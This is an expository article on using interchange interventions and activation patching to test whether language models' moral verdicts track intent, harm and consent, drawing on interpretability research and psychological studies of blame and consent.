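# Interchange interventions on intent, harm and consent in language models' moral judgments

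## What an interchange test of moral judgment asks

In an interchange intervention, an experimenter runs a neural network on one input, replaces part of its internal state with the state it had on a different input, and records how the output changes. The method belongs to mechanistic interpretability, the study of how a model's internal computations produce its answers. Applied to moral judgment, it can test whether a language model's verdict on an action depends on the factors people weigh when they blame someone, such as whether the person meant to do harm, whether harm occurred and whether the other party consented.

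Consider two short scenarios:

- Ruth shuts the car door on her brother's hand by accident. The door breaks two of his fingers.
- Ruth shuts the car door on her brother's hand on purpose. The door breaks two of his fingers.

The injury is the same and only Ruth's intention differs. Most people would blame her far more in the deliberate case, and a current language model will very probably answer the same way. This agreement has at least two possible explanations. The model may form an internal value for whether Ruth meant to hurt her brother, and its verdict may depend on that value. Or training may have tied the words "on purpose" to condemnation, in which case Ruth's state of mind plays no part in the answer. Such a rule is a shortcut, because it gives the expected verdict in most cases by using a cue, here the words "on purpose", that merely goes along with the factor that matters, here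 intent.

A cue and the factor it suggests can each occur without the other. Suppose Ruth shuts the door on purpose, to keep the rain out, and does not see her brother's hand. The cue "on purpose" is present, but she does not intend to injure him. If instead she sees his hand on the frame, waits until he looks away and shuts the door, the intent is there without the cue. A model that judges both cases correctly is not simply reacting to "on purpose", but it could be reacting to another cue, such as the sinister-sounding "waits until he looks away". No experimenter can list every cue in advance, which is the reason for looking inside the model.

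### Inside a single run

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers, and passes these vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer updates the vector at every token, partly using information from earlier tokens. The vector at one token after one layer is called a hidden state. Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta, has 32 layers, so a 30-token scenario produces 960 hidden states of 4,096 numbers each.

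The model's answer comes from the hidden state at the last token, which a final step converts into a score for every possible next token. Liga, Yu and Magnini (2026), in *Disambiguating Moral Circuits and Moral Features in Language Models*, give the example of the prompt "Stealing medicine for a dying child is morally", which a model may continue with "justified" or "wrong". The difference between the scores of two such words is a convenient measure of the verdict because it can shift even when the preferred word stays the same.

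The experimenter controls the whole computation, so she can also overwrite a hidden state partway through. She runs the model on the deliberate scenario and saves the hidden state at, say, the last token after layer 15. Then she runs it on the accident and replaces the hidden state at the same token and layer with the saved one. The remaining layers compute from the saved state, and she reads off the verdict. The accident is the base, the scenario being judged, and the deliberate case is the source, which supplies the hidden state.

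Researchers call this operation activation patching, and some, as in the survey *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (2026), also call it an "interchange intervention". In the stricter sense, an interchange intervention also requires the experimenter to predict the result of the swap from an explicit hypothesis before looking at it. Geiger, Lu and colleagues (2021) explain the idea in *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* with a network that adds three digits. The hypothesis is that the network first adds the first two digits and stores their sum at a particular location. The network outputs 6 for 1, 2, 3 and 15 for 4, 5, 6. If the hypothesis is right, copying the state at that location from the second run into the first should change the output to 4 + 5 + 3 = 12.

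### Three grades of evidence

The easiest evidence to collect is behavioural evidence that the verdict changes when the text changes. For example, a model might answer "wrong" when Ruth acts on purpose and "acceptable" when she acts by accident. In *Procedural Dilemma Generation for Evaluating Moral Reasoning in Humans and Language Models* (2024), permissibility ratings changed when the text made the harm a means to the agent's end. But an experimenter can change Ruth's intention only by changing the words, so a response to the words explains the result just as well as a response to her intention.

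High agreement with people does not settle the matter either. An earlier study reported a correlation of .95 between the ratings of GPT-3.5 and those of human participants on 464 moral scenarios. In *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology*, Schröder, Morgenroth and colleagues (2025) took 30 of these scenarios and made small edits that greatly changed the meaning. For some scenarios, human ratings changed a lot while those of GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, barely moved. In one, a person cuts off an elder's beard "to shame him", which the edit changed to "to shave him". On a scale where negative numbers mean that the act is immoral, the human rating rose from −2.94 to 0.48, and the model's went from −3.90 to −3.82. In another, an elderly neighbor shut out of an elevator became an elderly mosquito. The human rating rose from −2.36 to 1.22, and the model's only from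 −3.47 to −3.28. Other edits did affect the model, and replacing "broke" with "took" in a scenario about a wounded combatant's hand moved its rating by more than a point.

Decoding provides stronger evidence because it looks for the factor inside the model. Researchers collect hidden states from many scenarios, label each scenario as deliberate or accidental, and train a simple classifier, known as a probe, to predict the label from the hidden state. The probe might then correctly classify injuries as deliberate or accidental in 95 per cent of new scenarios. This would show that the hidden states carry information about intent, or about something that goes along with it, but not whether the verdict depends on that information.

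Geiger and colleagues show the gap between what a probe can read and what affects the output with a tiny hand-written network. It takes three digits and has three internal units, which hold the sum of the first two digits, the sum of all three, and the third digit. The output gives the sum of all three a weight of one and the other two units a weight of zero. A probe can read the sum of the first two digits perfectly from its unit, but changing that unit can't affect the output. They found a similar pattern in a version of Google's language model BERT trained to classify logical relations between sentences. Probes recovered the relation between two noun phrases at nearly every location they examined, but swaps had the predicted effect at only a few.

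Newer work suggests that the gap can be wide. In *Lagged Coupling*, Xun (2026) studied six Pythia models, from 160 million to 12 billion parameters, at eight stages of training each. Probes read the target variable almost perfectly from the earliest stage on (at least 0.99 on a measure where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance). Xun then steered the models by adding the probe's direction to the hidden state. This had no detectable effect on the answer in 43 of the 48 combinations of model and stage, and in four of the other five it pushed the answer the wrong way. The tasks had no moral content, and steering along a probe's direction is a weaker tool than a swap, so the numbers can't be applied to verdicts on Ruth. They do show that an accurate probe doesn't guarantee that steering along its direction will change the answer as intended. In related work, *Causal Tongue-Tie* (2026) reports that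 probes recovered the direction of cause and effect with an accuracy of at least 0.94 in models that answered yes-or-no questions about it wrongly.

The strongest grade requires changing the internal value while leaving the text alone. Its example sentence is, "When the accident runs with the intent value from the deliberate scenario, the model answers 'wrong', although its prompt still contains the words 'by accident'." The prompt has not changed, so the copied value must have affected the verdict.

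A swap alone does not show what the copied vector contained. A full hidden state may carry the source's topic, tone and any cues along with the intent. Methods such as distributed alignment search try to copy less by learning which part of a hidden state plays the role of one variable. The choice of source also matters, because if every deliberate source contains "on purpose", a successful swap may have moved that cue rather than the intent.

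### Intent and harm as equations

The experimenter needs a causal model to predict what a swap should do. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2023) defines a causal model as a set of variables, each with its possible values, and a mechanism for each variable that determines its value from the values of the others. Intervening on a variable means replacing its mechanism with a constant and recomputing the variables that depend on it.

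For Ruth, three variables are enough. Let *I* be 1 if the agent meant to cause the injury and 0 if not, and let *H* be 1 if the injury occurred and 0 if not. The text of the scenario fixes both. Let *B* be the amount of blame, with the equation

*B* = 2*I* + *H*

The weights 2 and 1 are made up for illustration, and experiments on human judgment would have to supply the real rule. With these weights the model gives four cases:

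| Scenario | *I* | *H* | *B* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ruth shuts the door and nobody is near it | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Ruth shuts the door on his hand by accident | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Ruth tries to shut the door on his hand, but he pulls it away | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| Ruth shuts the door on his hand on purpose | 1 | 1 | 3 |

If the accident is the base and the failed attempt is the source, swapping only intent gives 2 × 1 + 1 = 3, because the intent comes from the attempt and the broken fingers from the accident. This is more blame than either scenario receives. A language model's scores are not in these units, so in practice the prediction is that the verdict becomes about as harsh as the one for the deliberate injury. If the verdict does not change, the copied state made no difference. If it becomes only as harsh as the one for the failed attempt, the copied state probably contained a final verdict, or everything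 about the source, rather than a separate value for intent.

A shortcut can be written in the same notation. Let *C* be 1 if the text contains the words "on purpose", and suppose that the verdict follows 2*C* + *H*. If the scenarios use that phrase in every deliberate case and nowhere else, the two rules give the same verdicts on all four rows, so those verdicts cannot distinguish them. The case of the rain can, because Ruth shuts the door on purpose but means no injury, so *C* is 1 and *I* is 0. With that case as the source and the accident as the base, swapping the intent value should leave blame at 1, whereas swapping the cue should raise it to 3. The interchange intervention accuracy is the share of many such pairs on which the network's answer matches the causal model's prediction.

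Researchers wrote equations for blame before anyone applied the idea to language models. *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility* (Joseph Halpern and Max Kleiman-Weiner, 2018) defines intention and blameworthiness in causal models with probabilities added. It treats blameworthiness as a degree between 0 and 1, based on comparisons with what would have happened if the agent had acted differently. The equation for Ruth is much cruder, but it allows what a swap test needs, which is to change intent, hold harm fixed and compute the result.

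### What researchers have tested so far

Nobody appears to have published the full test. Six searches of the preprint server arXiv on 4 December 2026 found no study that swaps intent, harm and consent separately and scores the result against a model of human blame. The searches did not cover the open web, so such a study may exist elsewhere.

Liga and colleagues come closest to this test. In 14 open models, they copied the output of attention heads, the parts of a layer that bring in information from earlier tokens, between runs on two versions of a short phrase, such as comforting and mocking a crying child. The heads that shifted the moral answer accounted for the same share of the effect when the phrases differed in manners, prudence, taste or the quality of evidence. This suggests that those heads, at least, are not specific to morality. But the study does not separate intent from harm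 or consent, because it compares moral norms with other norms, and it has no equation for blame to check the swaps against.

Wu and Shi (2026), in *Large language models underrepresent malice and overreport virtue*, did something close to a test of intent by steering. They started from the premise that a model can reach the same verdict as a person without inferring the motive. They had Gemma 4 12B, an open model from Google, rate the motives of a doctor who reports a colleague for billing an insurer for services he never provided. They trained probes on 70 everyday events, each in four versions that differ only in the sentence giving the person's reason. When the scenario stated outright that the doctor wanted to harm his colleague, the probe's reading for that motive rose to between 0.90 and 1.01, where 1 is the level of the training texts that state it.

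Wu and Shi then pushed the hidden state along the direction of a malevolent motive, and the ratings of both malevolent motives, self-interest and intent to harm, reached the human level. The model's answers about motives therefore respond to this internal direction. However, because one push moved both ratings, it is unclear whether the direction represents intent to harm specifically or bad motives in general. Wu and Shi also chose the size of the push, whereas an interchange intervention would have taken the value from another scenario. Finally, they measured ratings of motives, and the model's verdict on the act might not have changed with those ratings.

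*Analysing Moral Bias in Finetuned LLMs through Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) examines whether models call a side effect intentional, which is a judgment about intent rather than blame. *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that intervening on directions for broad moral concerns shifted the models' moral judgments, but it does not vary intent or consent separately. *Frame-Conditioned Moral Computation in LLaMA 3.1-8B-Instruct* (2026) is an observational audit of one model on 54 moral prompts. It hypothesizes that a prompt's vocabulary selects which internal features dominate, but acknowledges that its design cannot distinguish this from several alternatives, including overlap in wording, counting and genuine reasoning about the case.

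The best sign that the full test is feasible comes from work outside moral judgment. *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs* (2025) applies interchange interventions to a causal model of how a language model tracks what characters in a story believe. A belief, like an intention, is a state of mind that readers often have to infer, and the study treats it as a variable whose value can be swapped to test a prediction. Its questions are about what a character thinks is true, and the stories don't involve judging anyone's blame.

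## How people combine intent and harm when they blame

The equation for Ruth gave intent twice the weight of harm, but those weights were only illustrative. To check a swap against human judgment, an experimenter needs the rule people follow, which psychologists have been measuring for decades. They usually write several versions of one story, varying the agent's state of mind and the outcome separately, and ask volunteers to rate each version. The ratings show how much each factor counts and whether one changes the effect of another.

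### The question decides the weights

*Crime and punishment* (Cushman, 2008) starts with two drunk drivers who lose control on the same snowy day. One hits a neighbor's tree, and the other hits and kills a young girl. In Massachusetts, the first could expect a $250 fine, while the second faced at least two and a half years in prison. They behaved equally badly, so the difference in punishment comes from what their cars happened to hit.

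Cushman independently varied whether the agent in each story believed the act would cause harm, whether she wanted it to, and whether it did. In one story, Jenny is welding metal in a sculpture class while her partner holds one of the pieces. She either wants to burn her partner's hand or only wants to join the metal, and she either thinks the heat will travel down the piece or thinks the weld is safe. The metal then either burns her partner or the partner happens to let go in time. Philosophers commonly call a result intentional when the agent both foresaw and wanted it, so this design splits intent into belief and desire.

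Eight such stories, each in eight versions, made 64 scenarios. Cushman asked each of four groups of 160 online volunteers a different question, which they answered on a seven-point scale. The table shows the share of the variation among versions of a story that each factor explained. Random error and interactions between factors account for the rest.

| Question | Belief | Desire | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
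| How wrong was the behavior? | 62% | 21% | 3% |
| Was it permissible or forbidden? | 63% | 21% | 3% |
| How much blame does the agent deserve? | 50% | 13% | 22% |
| How much should the agent be punished? | 38% | 30% | 20% |

The square roots of these percentages give the factors' relative weights in an equation, because each factor is present in half of the scenarios and its percentage is therefore proportional to the square of its effect on the rating. For blame, the weights are about 7.1 for belief, 3.6 for desire and 4.7 for harm. Foreseeing and wanting the harm together therefore add about 2.3 times as much blame as causing it does, which is close to the ratio of 2 to 1 in Ruth's equation. For wrongness, the ratio is about 7 to 1.

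An experimenter therefore has to choose whether to ask about wrongness or punishment before she can write the equation. Suppose she runs Ruth's failed attempt through a language model with the harm value from the deliberate injury. An unchanged answer matches people if the question is how wrong Ruth's behavior was, because the human data predict almost no change, but it is evidence against a match if the question is how much Ruth should be punished. Liga and colleagues asked whether an act is morally "wrong" or "justified", so their prompts call for the wrongness equation.

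Volunteers blamed agents whose attempts failed, and state of mind affected blame about as much without harm as with it. Two interactions in the blame ratings were statistically significant, but each explained less than 0.1 per cent of the variation. Cushman had not expected the factors to be so nearly additive. Attribution theory, the branch of psychology that studies how people trace events to causes, usually treats causing harm and intending it as two requirements for blame, so a failed attempt should receive no blame and intent should matter only when harm occurs.

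Belief also counted for more than desire. Serving a guest a cake you believe is poisoned is wrong even if you wish the guest no harm, whereas hoping a cake is poisoned, without reason to think so, seems much less serious. If a set of scenarios changes belief and desire together, researchers cannot tell which of the two a swap has changed.

### Harm that someone else causes

The additive pattern held when the agent either caused harm or no harm occurred. Cushman then changed the no-harm case so that Jenny's partner lets go of the metal in time but picks up another hot piece and gets burned anyway. Harm now occurs in every version, whether or not Jenny causes it.

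This made little difference to judgments of wrongness, but it changed blame a lot. Causation explained 56 per cent of the variation in blame, compared with 22 per cent for the outcome in the earlier experiment. Volunteers were more willing to excuse Jenny when another piece of metal burned her partner than when nobody got hurt. They also gave her beliefs more weight when she caused the burn than when she did not. This interaction explained 5 per cent of the variation in both blame and punishment.

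Cushman checked this odd result with a new story. A runner sprinkles poppy seeds on a rival's salad, wrongly believing that the rival has a deadly allergy to them. In one version the rival is unharmed, and in the other he dies because the salad also contains hazelnuts, to which he is allergic. Among 200 readers of each version, 34.5 per cent gave the runner no prison time when the rival died and 19.5 per cent when he lived. With 100 new readers of each version, the figures were 45 and 16 per cent. Readers who did give prison time gave similar sentences in both versions.

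Cushman calls this "blame blocking" and explains it with two processes. In one, people start from a harm and look for whoever caused it, and in the other, they start from an act and examine the agent's state of mind. When the rival dies, readers looking for the cause find the hazelnuts, and some never consider the poisoner's intentions. The prison result comes from a single pair of stories, and Cushman notes that its interpretation depends partly on finding no difference among those who punished. Still, adding a death made punishment less likely, which is a problem for a causal model in which *H* means only that harm occurred. *H* has to mean harm that the agent caused, and the model needs another term for cases where something else caused the harm.

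### Actions, omissions and side effects

People can differ in whether they think someone caused or intended a result, even when the outcome is the same. They usually judge killing to be worse than letting die, and harming someone as a means to a goal to be worse than harming them as a side effect. Cushman and Young (2011), in *Patterns of Moral Judgment Derive From Nonmoral Psychological Representations*, argue that these distinctions affect moral judgments mostly by changing how much causation and intent people see. A causal model could instead give each distinction its own arrow to the verdict.

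They tested this on cases with almost no moral content. In the moral version of one story, a driver is rushing five dying people to hospital with a cord hanging from his car. He either knocks a climber off a cliff with the cord or drives past a falling climber who could have grabbed it. In the other version, a rock replaces the climber and the driver is late for the theater. Twenty people rated each set of stories on seven-point scales, where 1 meant that the agent very much caused or intended the result. In the cases without moral stakes, people rated actions as more causal than omissions (1.80 and 3.79 on average). Whether the result was a means or a side effect made no difference to causation ratings (2.71 and 2.66), but people rated results used as a means as more intended (2.88 and 4.03).

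Another experiment, with 500 people, removed either intent or harm from the scenarios. In accidents, where there was no intent, people no longer judged harm as a means worse than harm as a side effect. In failed attempts, where there was no harm, they no longer judged actions worse than omissions. Even when the agent both intended and caused the harm, the differences were only about 0.3 points for means and 0.2 for actions on a seven-point scale, so which differences disappeared matters more here than their size. In a further experiment, the gap between actions and omissions was 1.34 points for punishment and 0.97 for wrongness. That fits the view that causation matters more for punishment than for wrongness, although Cushman and Young acknowledge that participants may simply have followed the law, which rarely punishes omissions.

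A swap can test the same idea in a language model. If making a harm the means to an end changes the verdict through judged intent, then giving a side-effect scenario the intent value from the matching means scenario should reproduce the change. If the wording affects the verdict in some other way, some of the difference should remain after the swap.

### Where intent counts for less

The weight of intent also depends on the kind of act. Young and Saxe (2011), in *When ignorance is no excuse*, compared harms such as poisoning with purity violations such as incest or eating taboo food. In their first experiment, 241 participants rated the wrongness of acts out of 7. Intentional harm scored 6.68 and accidental harm 2.05. Intentional incest scored 6.03 and accidental incest 4.24. Eating dog meat or drinking urine scored 6.29 when intentional and 5.28 when accidental.

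A later experiment crossed intent with outcome in a story about a food allergy and a story about sleeping with a sibling. The 177 participants each rated one version, and the average ratings were as follows:

| Version | Harm | Incest |
|---|---|---|
| Innocent intent, nothing bad happens | 2.50 | 2.86 |
| Innocent intent, violation occurs | 3.16 | 4.40 |
| Guilty intent, nothing bad happens | 6.00 | 4.20 |
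| Guilty intent, violation occurs | 6.50 | 6.40 |

Averaging the differences gives the weight of each factor. In the allergy story, guilty intent adds about 3.4 points and a bad outcome about 0.6. This ratio of nearly 6 to 1 is close to the ratio for wrongness in Cushman's data, even though the stories and participants are different. In the incest story, intent adds about 1.7 points and the outcome about 1.9. Neither story showed a significant interaction between the two factors, so an additive model still fits both, but with different weights.

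Several simpler explanations failed. Participants did not find accidental incest more upsetting than accidental poisoning, or think that the person had more control, knowledge or intent. Disgust ratings also followed a different pattern from moral ratings, since participants judged intentional purity violations more wrong than accidental ones but not significantly more disgusting. Judgments of incest also depended on what almost happened. Participants rated nearly sleeping with an actual sibling, before a fire alarm interrupted, at 5.65, and sleeping with a stranger mistaken for a sibling at 4.20. For harm, the two kinds of failed attempt got almost the same rating.

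If a language model weighs intent as these participants did, the same intent swap should therefore move its verdict about half as far in an incest story as in an allergy story. There is no obvious reason to expect this difference if the model instead relies on a shortcut that responds to phrases such as "on purpose".

The weights also vary with the judge. In *Mental states* (2026), a review of research on when intentions matter to moral judgment, Kupfer, Fessler and colleagues report that children of about three often blame accidental and deliberate harm equally. Adults under mental strain judge accidents more harshly, even though they still recognize them as accidents. Because a set of weights describes a particular group of people under particular conditions, the experimenter should take the weights from people who answered the same question about the same scenarios.

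### A path to blame

An equation that adds up factors treats them all alike. Malle, Guglielmo and Monroe (2014), in *A Theory of Blame*, propose that people consider the factors in order, with each answer determining what they consider next:

- They notice that an event violated a norm.
- They ask whether a person or group caused it. If nobody did, they may be sad or angry, but there is no one to blame.
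- They ask whether the agent brought it about intentionally.
- If so, they consider the agent's reasons. Good reasons leave little blame, and bad ones leave a lot.
- If not, they ask whether the agent should have prevented the event (obligation) and whether she could have (capacity).

Suppose Ruth knowingly shuts the door on her brother's hand because a dog is lunging at him. Her reason may excuse her. If she shuts it by accident, she had no reason for hurting him, so her blame depends on whether she should have looked and whether she could have seen the hand in the dark. In an earlier account, Malle, Guglielmo and Monroe (2012) call this a "step model" and note that intentionality is irrelevant if no agent caused the event.

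The path model concerns blame. Malle and colleagues distinguish blame, a judgment of a person, from wrongness, a judgment of an act. People expect anyone who blames someone to be able to justify it by pointing to what that person knew, intended or could have prevented, but they often call an act wrong without being able to say why.

Failed attempts are hard to explain with the path model. If the event that starts the process must be an injury, the model wrongly predicts that Cushman's volunteers would blame no one for a failed attempt. But Malle and colleagues count actions such as firing a gun at someone as events, so an attempt can itself be the norm violation. The model can then account for blame of a would-be poisoner whose victim is unharmed. To explain blame blocking as well, people would have to judge the attempt when nobody is hurt but switch to the injury when someone is. The order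 of the steps alone doesn't require that switch.

In *Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning*, Yu, Kong and colleagues (2026) apply factors from the path model to language models. They use intention, foreknowledge, controllability and obligation, among others, to predict whether steering a model's hidden states should increase or decrease the blame it assigns.

### When harm changes the judged intent

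There is also evidence that a bad outcome makes people see more intent, so intent and harm may not be separate inputs to blame. In the best-known example, from 2003, the philosopher Joshua Knobe asked people about a chief executive who approves a profitable program, knowing that it will affect the environment and not caring either way. People tend to say that he harmed the environment intentionally when the program harms it, but that he did not help it intentionally when the program helps it, even though his attitude is the same in both cases. Psychologists call this the Knobe effect or the side-effect effect.

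Cushman and Young found a similar influence in their own data. When a life was at stake, people saw more causation and intent in harm by physical contact than in harm without it, but the difference disappeared when the victim was an object. In another experiment they describe, people held a driver more responsible for a crash on a slippery road when he was racing home to hide cocaine than when he was hiding an anniversary present.

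There is no agreed explanation for why people call bad side effects intentional more readily than good ones. *Two Distinct Moral Mechanisms for Ascribing and Denying Intentionality* argues from behavioral and brain data that emotion drives the judgment that a bad side effect was intentional, while a separate mechanism leads people to deny intent when the side effect is good. According to In-Mind's *CEO's, morality, and minds*, people may instead apply different thresholds for calling good and bad outcomes intentional. The difference matters for an interchange intervention because, if only the threshold moves, the harm changes the answer to "Did he do it intentionally?" but not the estimate of what the executive had in mind. An internal value for that estimate would then contain no information about the harm.

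Dyadic morality, a theory developed by the psychologist Kurt Gray and others, builds the influence of harm into moral judgment itself. On this theory, people understand every moral situation as an intentional agent harming a vulnerable victim. Varshney (2026), in *An Algebraic Exposition of the Theory of Dyadic Morality*, writes the theory as a set of equations, in which suffering is evidence of intent:

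Pr(intent | suffering) ∝ Pr(suffering | intent) × Pr(intent)

Varshney's version also conditions on how directly the agent caused the harm. To see how the rule works, suppose a reader thinks there is a 30 per cent chance that Ruth meant to hurt her brother, and that he would get hurt in 80 per cent of cases where she meant it and 20 per cent of cases where she did not. Learning that his fingers were broken raises the reader's estimate that she meant it to 0.24 / (0.24 + 0.14), or about 63 per cent.

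This reasoning is sensible when the story leaves Ruth's intention unclear. Varshney goes further and claims that people read suffering as evidence of intent even when the story states otherwise. That claim is hard to reconcile with Cushman's scenarios, which state what the agent believed and wanted. If harm had made the acts in those stories seem more intentional, it should also have made them seem more wrong, because judgments of wrongness depend mostly on the agent's state of mind. Yet the outcome explained only 3 per cent of the variation in those judgments. Kupfer and colleagues raise the same objection to theories in which outcomes affect moral judgments by changing what people think was in the agent's mind.

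Another problem with Varshney's starting formula is that it would give a failed attempt that causes no harm a wrongness score of zero, because it multiplies the agent's intentionality, the victim's vulnerability and the causing of harm. But participants who read Young and Saxe's allergy story rated a failed attempt 6.00 out of 7. Varshney calls the multiplication a placeholder and says the paper formalizes the theory rather than defending it.

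Harm may also affect how careless people think someone was. A reader who learns that Ruth broke her brother's fingers may decide that she should have looked before shutting the door. Kupfer and colleagues cite a 2019 study by Markus Kneer and Edouard Machery in which people inferred more negligence from severe harm than from minor harm. People still punished severe harm more when the researchers controlled for perceived negligence, so perceived carelessness explains only part of the effect.

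### Three rival equations

*Moral judgment as information processing* (Guglielmo, 2015) distinguishes the information people use in moral judgment from the process that turns it into a verdict. Ratings are good evidence about the information but weaker evidence about the process, because different processes can produce the same ratings. The findings above suggest three processes, which the examples about Ruth can separate. As before, *I* is 1 if she meant to cause the injury, *H* is 1 if she caused it, *B* is blame, and the weights are illustrative. Consent would add another variable, since moral judgment also depends on the mind of the person affected.

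The **additive model** is the equation already given for Ruth:

*B* = 2*I* + *H*

The **path model** needs more variables. Let *E* be 1 if she caused an event that violates a norm, *R* be 1 if her reasons justify an intentional act, *O* be 1 if she should have prevented an accidental one, and *K* be 1 if she could have:

*B* = *E* × [3*I*(1 − *R*) + (1 − *I*) × *O* × *K*]

The terms in brackets are the two branches, and the value of *I* determines which one applies. An unjustified intentional injury gets a blame of 3, and an accident gets 1 if Ruth should and could have prevented it. If an attempt counts as the event, this simple version also gives a blame of 3 to a failed attempt, so it does not reproduce the finding that failed attempts receive less blame than successful ones.

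In the **feedback model**, harm raises the intent that people judge her to have had, *J*, which then determines most of the blame:

*J* = *I* + 0.25*H*

*B* = 2*J* + 0.5*H*

Substituting the first line into the second gives *B* = 2*I* + *H*, the same as the additive model. The two models predict the same blame on ordinary scenarios, so collecting more blame ratings alone would not help distinguish them.

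A swap can distinguish them because it changes the intent value without recomputing it from the text. In the feedback model, the experimenter copies *J*, which already includes a contribution from the harm in the source. The table gives the blame each model predicts when only the intent value is swapped. The predictions assume that Ruth had no good reason to hurt her brother and that she should and could have prevented the accident. In the harmless case, Ruth shuts the door with nobody near it.

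| Base | Source of the intent value | Additive | Path | Feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accident | Failed attempt | 3 | 3 | 2.5 |
| Accident | Deliberate injury | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Harmless case | Accident | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Harmless case | Deliberate injury | 2 | 0 | 2.5 |

The top row shows the familiar additive result. In the feedback model, *J* is 1 when the source is the failed attempt, because it caused no harm. Adding the accident's broken fingers gives a blame of 2 × 1 + 0.5 = 2.5. When the source is the deliberate injury, *J* is 1.25 and blame is 3. The feedback model is the only one of the three in which sources with the same intent but different outcomes lead to different verdicts.

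The path model differs from the other two in the harmless case. Copying in the intent to injure adds 2 points in the additive model, but the path model predicts no blame because *E* is still 0. This assumes the swap doesn't change *E*. If people count shutting the door with intent to injure as an attempt, and therefore as a norm violation, the model needs an arrow from *I* to *E*.

The two models also differ when Ruth could not have prevented the accident, for example because it happened in complete darkness. When the experimenter swaps in the deliberate intent, the additive model rises by 2 from a starting value of 1, while the path model rises by 3 from 0. A language model that follows the path should therefore respond more strongly to the same swap when the accident was unavoidable.

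The path model also creates a practical difficulty. After the swap, the accident has an intentional agent, so the equation needs a value for *R*, whether her reasons were good. The text of an accident usually gives no reasons for causing it, and a language model that follows the path may never have computed *R*. The table assumes that *R* is 0. A better design would state a motive in every version, for example that Ruth was angry with her brother that day, so that the reason is available whether or not she acts on it.

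Adding all the arrows from dyadic morality would create a loop. In Varshney's equations, seeing someone as more of an agent makes that person seem less vulnerable, vulnerability affects suffering, and suffering affects judged intent. An experimenter therefore cannot set intent and then compute everything else from it in order. The feedback model avoids the loop by separating the intent stated in the text, *I*, from the intent the reader infers, *J*.

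The effect expected under the feedback model is small and easy to mistake for the effect of a badly targeted swap. If the copied state contains information about the injury as well as the intent, putting the accident's state into the harmless case will also raise blame. The experimenter can check for this by asking the patched model a factual question, such as whether anyone was hurt. If the answer changes from no to yes, the swap has carried over information about the injury. If the answer stays the same while blame rises, the extra blame is more likely to have come through judged intent.

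## Consent as a factor in moral judgment

Intent and harm each make an act more blameworthy, so an equation can give each a weight, but the effect of consent depends on the act. Suppose Ruth deliberately pushes a needle through her brother's earlobe. Her intent and the hole are the same whether he asked for a piercing or told her to leave him alone, but few people would blame her at all if he asked. Now suppose she takes his bicycle for the afternoon and brings it back undamaged. If he refused to lend it, the only thing she did wrong was take it without his permission.

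Consent should cancel blame where there is some and otherwise do nothing. The legal theorist Heidi Hurd writes that it turns "a battery into a handshake; a theft into a gift". A fixed weight for consent can't reproduce this effect. In the additive equation, *B* = 2*I* + *H*, a deliberate injury gets a blame of 3, so consent would need a weight of −3 to cancel it. Ruth would then get a blame of −3 for shutting the door of an empty car at her brother's request, as if she had earned credit.

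### What people count as consent

An experimenter who wants to swap a consent value first has to decide which scenarios contain consent. On the standard view in philosophy and law, people consent only if they agree knowingly, competently and freely, so lies, incapacity and threats invalidate consent. In *Commonsense Consent* (2020), Roseanna Sommers tested whether ordinary Americans share this view. In one of her scenarios, Ellen refuses to sleep with married men, Frank falsely tells her that he is single, and she agrees to sleep with him. On a scale from 0 to 100, 100 respondents gave an average rating of 77 for whether Ellen consented, and 32 per cent gave the maximum. They rated the wrongness of Frank's behavior at 85. Most respondents also saw consent when a surgeon lied about insurance, when police lied about what they were looking for, and when a seller lied about termites.

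Respondents may have meant only that Ellen said yes. Sommers tested this by comparing a lie with a threat. Kevin either tells Ann that he isn't married, when he is, or threatens to reveal an embarrassing secret unless she sleeps with him. Both versions end with the same sentence, in which Ann sleeps with Kevin. The average consent rating was 76 after the lie and 31 after the threat, although other respondents had rated the two tactics about equally wrong. In another experiment, Kevin gets Ann so drunk that she can hardly stand, and she agrees to sleep with him. Respondents rated this as less consensual than the lie but more consensual than the threat. These scenarios are useful for testing language models because a model that relied on words of agreement would misjudge them.

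Another experiment shows which blame consent removes. Sophia is about to have ankle surgery under general anesthetic, and her surgeon offers to fix a bunion on her other foot at the same time. She wants this only if her insurance will pay. In one version he truthfully says that it won't, and she refuses. In the other he lies that it will, and she agrees. He performs the bunion surgery in both. The 101 respondents gave the following average ratings:

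| Question | She refused | He lied and she agreed |
|---|---|---|
| Did Sophia consent? (0 to 100) | 8 | 42 |
| Should he be punished for operating against her wishes? (1 to 7) | 6.18 | 5.04 |
| Should he be punished for lying? (1 to 7) | 5.98 | 6.46 |

When Sophia had agreed to the operation, respondents thought the surgeon deserved less punishment for operating but more for lying. When Sommers asked simply whether he should be punished, answers did not differ significantly between the two versions. Consent therefore seems to reduce blame for the act it covers, while other wrongs still count. An experimenter who asks a language model only whether the surgeon behaved wrongly could miss the effect of consent.

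Some lies do undermine consent. When a man pretended to be his twin brother to sleep with the brother's girlfriend, the consent rating was 26, compared with 79 for a lie about being married. To find out why, Sommers gave 604 people stories in which the lie that mattered more to the victim was less central to the act. In one, Brett volunteers for a medical demonstration because he wants students to learn something. Respondents saw more consent when the professor lied about whether the students would learn anything than when he lied about which part of Brett's body he would examine, even though Brett cared more about the teaching. Sommers concludes that a lie defeats consent when it concerns what the act essentially is.

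It is hard to say what is essential to an act without already relying on judgments of consent. Sommers (2023), in *Commonsense Consent and Action Representation*, tried two linguistic tests of how people represent actions and found that the "by" test predicted judgments of consent but the "basically doing" test did not. *Not What I Agreed To* proposes that when sex is obtained by deception, the victim's consent is valid but covers a different act from the one that happened. If that is right, a variable that records only whether someone consented leaves out what they consented to. Copying consent from a story about a bicycle into one about a piercing might then carry over permission for the wrong act, so it is safer to use a base and source that describe the same act.

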